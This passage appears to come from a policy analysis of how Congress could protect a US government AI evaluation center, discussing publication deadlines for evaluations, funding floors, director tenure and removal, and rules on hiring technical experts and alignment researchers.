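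The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its advisers en masse in January 2025. Congress had required some of their committees by law, which protected those committees from being abolished, but the department could still dismiss their members.

Congress could write a stronger statute that requires the center to publish each evaluation within 60 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It could fund the center at a fixed minimum instead of "up to" an amount, though a later Congress could change that. It could give the director a fixed term and require the secretary to explain any dismissal, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect senior officials from removal. Senate confirmation would give a director more standing, but it would let critics such as Cruz try to block the appointment of an alignment researcher.

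A publication rule would probably have made the most difference. It would have given staff a legal reason to refuse an informal order to keep quiet, and outsiders could have seen when a report was late. It would not have helped with a model that a company never submitted.

Other parts of the experts' access are much harder to protect by law. Congress can require a director to have relevant experience, but a computer security specialist with no interest in catastrophic risk would qualify as easily as Burns. Paul Christiano got his job because Raimondo's department wanted him, and a statute could not have made Lutnick's department want someone like him. Congress can require the center to send its findings to the White House, but it can't make a president act on them.

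Obernolte's bill might even make some findings harder to use. If the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models had relied on information that the company volunteered to the center, the bill's ban on using such information for regulation might have given Anthropic grounds to object.

Congress could also make it harder for experts to enter government. A Senate bill in the current Congress that covers the center would expand agencies' power to hire technical experts, but it has a section titled "Certifications and audits of temporary fellows". Judging by that title, the bill would add checks on the kind of short-term appointments that brought many of these researchers into government.
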